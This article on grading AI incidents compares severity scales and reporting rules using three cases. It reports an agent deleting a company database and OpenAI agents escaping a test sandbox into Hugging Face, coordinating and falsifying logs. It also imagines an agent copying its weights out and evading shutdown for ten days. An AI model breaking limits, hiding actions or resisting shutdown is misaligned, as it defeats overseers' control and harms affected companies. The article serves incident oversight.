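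One of the cases Gomez and colleagues discarded was a military targeting system, whose harm they estimated at level 5. They judged it outside the scope, even though their proposal excludes no uses, and suggest that such cases might need a separate referral route. Another case followed a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but had not alerted the police, because the case did not meet the company's internal threshold for a credible, imminent risk. The flowchart discarded the case because AI had not caused the shooting, but it shows how much can depend on a threshold that a company sets for itself.

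The missing definitions mostly concerned manipulation, psychological harm and loss of control. Some harms also have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI reported, for example, that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A harm that is always present in many countries would trigger an escalation every day, so Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal range and escalating when the rate rises above it. Banks monitor fraud in a similar way. The method might also suit small actions that agents take without instruction. A developer that normally sees 100 a day could investigate a day with 300, even if each was trivial.

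The information was also often missing. Developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it, which Gomez and colleagues see as a reason to make reporting mandatory. Assessors would also need to know whether the affected country could cope alone. Under the International Health Regulations, 196 countries assess their own capacity every year, but no similar assessment exists for AI incidents.

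In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez proposes as a next step to map who can observe what at each stage of an incident. Even a well-worded trigger won't work if its user cannot obtain the information it is based on.

### Channels between governments

Governments have begun to create channels for such warnings. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. They could therefore disagree about when to send an alert. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, so signatories would learn of an incident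 at Google only if Google or somebody else chose to tell them.

The United States and China have a separate arrangement. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese infrastructure, Chinese officials might take the intrusion for a deliberate attack. The US could use the channel to tell them quickly that the agent had acted without instructions. This might prevent retaliation, but they would have little reason to believe it without evidence such as logs.

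Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring organisation, independent of any one government, that would rely mainly on open sources. It could give other countries some warning when a government stays silent, but its access to information about private systems would be as limited as any other outsider's.

Governments, like companies, are reluctant to declare an incident. A government that uses the channel early reveals that one of its leading developers has lost control of an agent, and perhaps how capable the agent is, while much of the benefit goes to other countries. It would help to agree beforehand on a few events that each side must always report, because a warning would then be routine and less of an admission.

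## Three cases graded on every scale

Governments that want a short list of events they must always report to one another need to know which events would qualify under each scale. This section grades three cases on every scale to show how much the result depends on the scale chosen. The cases are the wiped Replit database, the break-in at Hugging Face and a hypothetical AI escape.

The grades are unofficial unless a sentence names another grader. The unofficial grades come from applying each scale's published wording to the known facts and some assumptions. For Replit, the assumptions are that the database belonged to a small company, its own staff restored the data from a backup within a day, and the episode cost $100,000. For Hugging Face, they are that the investigation and clean-up cost $10 million, the public platform kept running, and all the harm fell in one country.

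In the invented case, an agent copies its model's weights to three outside cloud companies in two countries. The copies rent more computing power with stolen accounts and disrupt orders and payments at 400 companies, some of them in the EU. The companies lose an average of $500,000 each, or $200 million in total. The developer cannot stop the copies, and new ones keep appearing until the cloud companies jointly delete the last of them on day ten. Nobody is hurt, and the logs contain no sign that the agent deceived its developer. The developer has signed the EU code, and its model is large enough for the American state laws to apply.

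| Scale or law | Replit database | Hugging Face break-in | Invented escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No | Probably not |
| US control incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo Research's three degrees | Deviation (34 of 100) | Deviation (47) | Deviation (56) |
| Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels, 0 to 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 or 5 |
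| Five-level harm scale and international response | 2, discard | 3, alert | 4, escalate |
| US cyber schema, 0 to 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| US-style cyber score, 0 to 100 | 53 | 33 | 70 |
| British cyber categories, 1 is worst | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Report required by US state law | No | No, according to a California official | Probably not |
| Report required by EU rules | No | Disputed, but OpenAI filed one | Yes |

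### The two definitions

The US definition covers all three cases, because each agent took a significant action that nobody had instructed and crossed a limit its operator had set. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, denied that the Hugging Face agent had gone rogue, saying "It was asked to do something, and it did it," as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. But NIST, NSA and CISA ask whether anyone directed the particular action. OpenAI had told its agents to solve hacking exercises, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

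The 2026 report's definition excludes the first two cases because their operators could regain control at modest cost. The invented escape comes closer to meeting it, because the copies were outside anyone's control for ten days. But stopping them took only a joint effort by three cloud companies, which was not "extremely costly". The $200 million in damage the copies caused doesn't count, because the definition concerns the cost of regaining control.

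The answer depends on one adverb in the definition, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, leaves out when it summarises regaining control as "expensive or even impossible". The escape would probably meet that looser test, so an official who had read only the summary might declare a loss of control that the report would not support.

### Damage in dollars

On the cost scale of Stix and colleagues, the invented escape scores 100 × log₁₀(200 million) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion), or 100 × 8.30 ÷ 14.74, which is about 56. A Bounded loss of control starts at 62, so the damage would have to be seven times as great to reach it. If they had used the lower of the two available government thresholds, Bounded would start at about 55 and the escape would just qualify.

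Their verbal descriptions lead to a different grade than their numbers. A Deviation is "relatively easy to contain", but in this case deletions failed for ten days. The case fits the description of a Bounded loss of control much better, since that is difficult but possible to contain.

The guess about Hugging Face's costs, however, doesn't affect its grade. The score would be 41 if the true figure were $1 million and 54 if it were $100 million, and both scores are Deviations.

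### Warning levels

The warning levels of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the state of the world, so each case is graded here as if it were the only evidence. The wiped database is Level 2 because it is an isolated incident in real use. If the agent had also misled its owner about the deletion, the case would be Level 3, because two indicators in one system are enough for that level.

In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents took access that nobody had given them, and some falsified their command records. They also worked together, which counts as manipulation because the definition includes coordination between AI systems that circumvents human control. The case reaches Level 4 because it combines three indicators with concealment and measurable harm. A grader who treated it as a finding from a controlled evaluation, because it began in a test, would assign only Level 1.

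The invented escape also reaches Level 4, because the copies ran outside their intended limits and undermined attempts to contain them. One route to Level 5 requires failed containment and correction, together with large-scale harm to people, the economy and national security. Harm of $200 million spread over 400 companies falls short of that. Level 5 also covers a system that has pursued misaligned goals on its own, with cascading effects across connected systems or critical infrastructure. The copies acted on their own for ten days, so the escape would reach Level 5 if the disruption spread from one company's systems to others, but it stays at Level 4 if they attacked each company separately.

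### International escalation

Gomez and colleagues would discard the Replit case because the harm was limited and easy to repair. They would issue an alert for the Hugging Face case because agents at other developers could break out in a similar way.

The date of the assessment could change this. One of their triggers for immediate escalation is that the developer lacks a confirmed ability to shut the system down. On 20 July OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible but was still finding running versions of the model, and it shut down the last one on 29 July. A strict assessor would have escalated on 20 July and downgraded the case to an alert on 30 July. The invented escape meets the same trigger as soon as the first deletion fails, before most of the damage.

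They also give a formula for the lasting damage, which they offer as background for regulators and not as a tool for the first hours:

I = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ

C is the basic cost per affected organisation, N is the number of affected organisations, D is the share of the harm that is irreversible, and Cᵣ is the cost of recovering to a new working state. In the invented case, C × N is $200 million and Cᵣ is assumed to be $20 million.

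A special rule makes control a precondition for technical and social recovery, so D is 1 for both as long as the developer cannot regain control, and the estimate is $220 million. If the copies are gone by day ten and 30% of the harm turns out to be permanent, D falls to 0.3 and the estimate to $80 million.

The rule makes sense for a system that is still doing damage, but it is too strict when victims can repair the damage themselves. A company can restore its orders from a backup whether or not anyone controls the copies.

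### The cyber score

The weights for the US-style score are the invented ones from the hospital example, and each answer again earns 1 to 5 points.

| Category | Weight | Replit database | Hugging Face break-in | Invented escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Observed activity | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Location of observed activity | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Actor characterisation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
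| Information impact | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Recoverability | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cross-sector dependency | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Potential impact | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Weighted sum** | **30** | **94** | **70** | **114** |
| **Score** | | **53** | **33** | **70** |

For Hugging Face, the score is 100 × (70 − 30) ÷ (150 − 30), or about 33. The deletion of one small company's database therefore ranks well above an attack by about 700 agents.

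The main reason is functional impact. CISA gives its top grade to any incident that makes a critical system unavailable, and it lets each organisation set its own thresholds for a loss of service. A small company's main database is critical to that company. Hugging Face gets only 2 points, on the assumption that its platform kept running.

Two points for functional impact may be too few. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) writes that the agents gained "root", or full administrative control, on production machines. CISA's example of a significant impact on a critical service is the compromise of a local administrator's account. Giving functional impact 4 points raises the total score to 43, still below Replit's 53.

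The severity schema ranks the two cases the other way round because it concerns effects on the country. A small company's lost database is highly unlikely to affect national security or public confidence, so it belongs at Level 0. The Hugging Face break-in might affect them, which matches the wording of Level 2. For the score to agree with the schema, the last two categories would need just over half of the total weight. CISA's real weights might favour national effects more, so the exact scores matter less than why they diverge.

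The invented escape would probably have a demonstrable effect on the economy or on public confidence, which puts it at Level 3.

If all the victims were British, the Replit case would be Category 5 in the British system because the customer is a small organisation, and the Hugging Face case would be Category 4 because the company is medium-sized, provided the impact on each was serious. The invented escape would be Category 3 if its victims included a large company, and Category 2 if they included an essential service. The Cyber Monitoring Centre would probably have no reason to grade the Replit or Hugging Face case.

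### An attacker with no motive

"Actor characterisation" is the hardest answer to fill in, because the category assumes that somebody is behind the attack. The table gives each agent 1 point, on the reasoning that no hostile person or state directed it. That is a guess, and the Hugging Face score changes with it:

| How the grader treats the actor | Points | Hugging Face score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the answer blank, which counts as zero | 0 | 31 |
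| An agent that nobody directed | 1 | 33 |
| A known criminal gang, as in the hospital example | 3 | 38 |
| As serious as the most dangerous attacker | 5 | 43 |

So the same break-in, with the same stolen code, scores higher if a gang did it than if an AI agent did. This makes sense for human attackers, since a gang that has succeeded once is likely to try again. But an agent's model may be running in thousands of other places, and each copy might do the same thing in similar circumstances, so the lack of a motive is poor evidence that the event won't be repeated.

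CISA's list of attack methods has a similar problem. The closest match for Replit's agent is "improper usage", which covers an authorised user who breaks an organisation's rules and describes the deletion fairly well. It would also describe what OpenAI's agents did inside OpenAI's own systems, but at Hugging Face the agents were intruders. A form that allows only one method per incident would leave out either the improper usage or the intrusion.

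### Whether the law requires a report

The legal results follow the damage even less closely. The invented escape causes $200 million in damage and its developer can't regain control for ten days, yet the American state laws probably don't require a report, because nobody was hurt, the damage is below $1 billion, and the agent is assumed not to have deceived its developer. In practice, a model that copied itself out might well have hidden something, and the developer would then have to consider the test for deception.

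Now suppose one of the disrupted companies schedules ambulances, and one patient is injured because of a delay. The developer must report the incident because a loss of control has led to bodily injury, but the dollar-based grades would barely change.

The EU code would give the developer five days to report the escape, because the model copied out its own weights. The Act probably also requires a report, if losses on this scale count as serious harm to property.

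### Why an ordinary cyber grade is not enough

Cyber scales were built to help victims and the people who assist them, and they do this reasonably well. A company whose database is gone needs help sooner than one that has had some code copied. But the same number can mislead people who use it to judge the agent. The limited damage at Hugging Face shows that the agents wanted or found little there, but not that they were incapable of doing more.

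Horatau would object that this overstates the AI's role, and would call the break-in a failure of security operations. OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another but let them all reach one shared component with network access, and engineers have known for decades to expect sandboxes to fail.

This criticism of the test environment is fair, and it explains how the agents got out. But a better sandbox would only have stopped them from acting. By OpenAI's account, they got past it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and repairing the sandbox doesn't change what that shows about the model. An incident record with only a score of 33 and a patched component would give no one a reason to check what else runs on that model.

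### What carries over from cyber practice

The most useful practice to borrow is the provisional grade. The Hugging Face case shows why an AI scale needs one. The break-in had ended a week before 20 July, but an honest grade on that date would have been different from one on 30 July.

Recoverability carries over too, and financial regulation offers a way to measure it. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), as Gomez and colleagues explain, financial firms in the EU must set and test a "recovery time objective" for their critical systems. They also set a "recovery point objective", which limits how much recent data they can lose. A developer could set a maximum time for stopping every running copy of a model and use drills to check whether it can meet that limit. With a one-hour target, OpenAI's ten days would have been an obvious failure even if Hugging Face had lost nothing.

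Recovery is harder to measure for an AI model than for a database. A company can restore a database to last night's version, but if someone has corrupted a model's training data, the only remedy may be to retrain the model.

The link between levels and actions is the third feature worth keeping. In the British scheme, the category determines who leads the response. The warning levels have no such link, so the Hugging Face case and the invented escape can both be Level 4, although the first needed an investigation and the second needed three cloud companies to act on the same day.

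### What an AI scale has to add

Four further questions separate the cases better than any of the totals.

| Question | Replit database | Hugging Face break-in | Invented escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people stop the system? | Yes, easily | Yes, but finding and stopping everything took ten days | Not for ten days |
| Did it conceal what it did? | Left open here | Yes, about 7% of the transcripts studied contained falsified records | No sign in the logs |
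| Do copies persist outside the operator's control? | No | None reported | Yes, until day ten |
| What ability did it show? | It used access it already had | It exploited an unknown flaw and coordinated hundreds of agents | It copied itself and kept itself running |

Stopping should count as confirmed only when somebody has done it, and the answer should include how long it took.

Concealment needs a narrow test, such as whether a log contains false entries, because investigators can check that but may never learn what an agent intended. A finding of "no sign" of concealment should remain provisional.

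For persistence, somebody has to decide when the incident is over, because no developer can prove that the last copy is gone. Gomez and colleagues borrow an idea from the clean-up of polluted land, where regulators may accept some remaining contamination if it is safe for the site's planned use. An incident team could agree in advance on a "target state", such as 30 days without any sign of a copy. The developer shouldn't set this target alone, because it involves judging how much risk is acceptable.

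Ability is the easiest of the four to exaggerate. An agent that enters a server through unprotected access has shown less ability than one that enters the same server by finding an unknown flaw. Graders should therefore record which barriers were working when the agent got past them. This would also answer much of Horatau's objection, because a badly built sandbox would lower the grade for ability without hiding what the agent did.

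Adding up the four answers would bring back the problem with totals. Attaching an action to each answer is simpler. A failed shutdown could require a call to the hosting company and the government within the hour, whatever the damage so far. Falsified records could require the developer to give the logs to someone outside the team that runs the agent. In the invented escape, the first call would go out on day one, when the bill was still close to zero.
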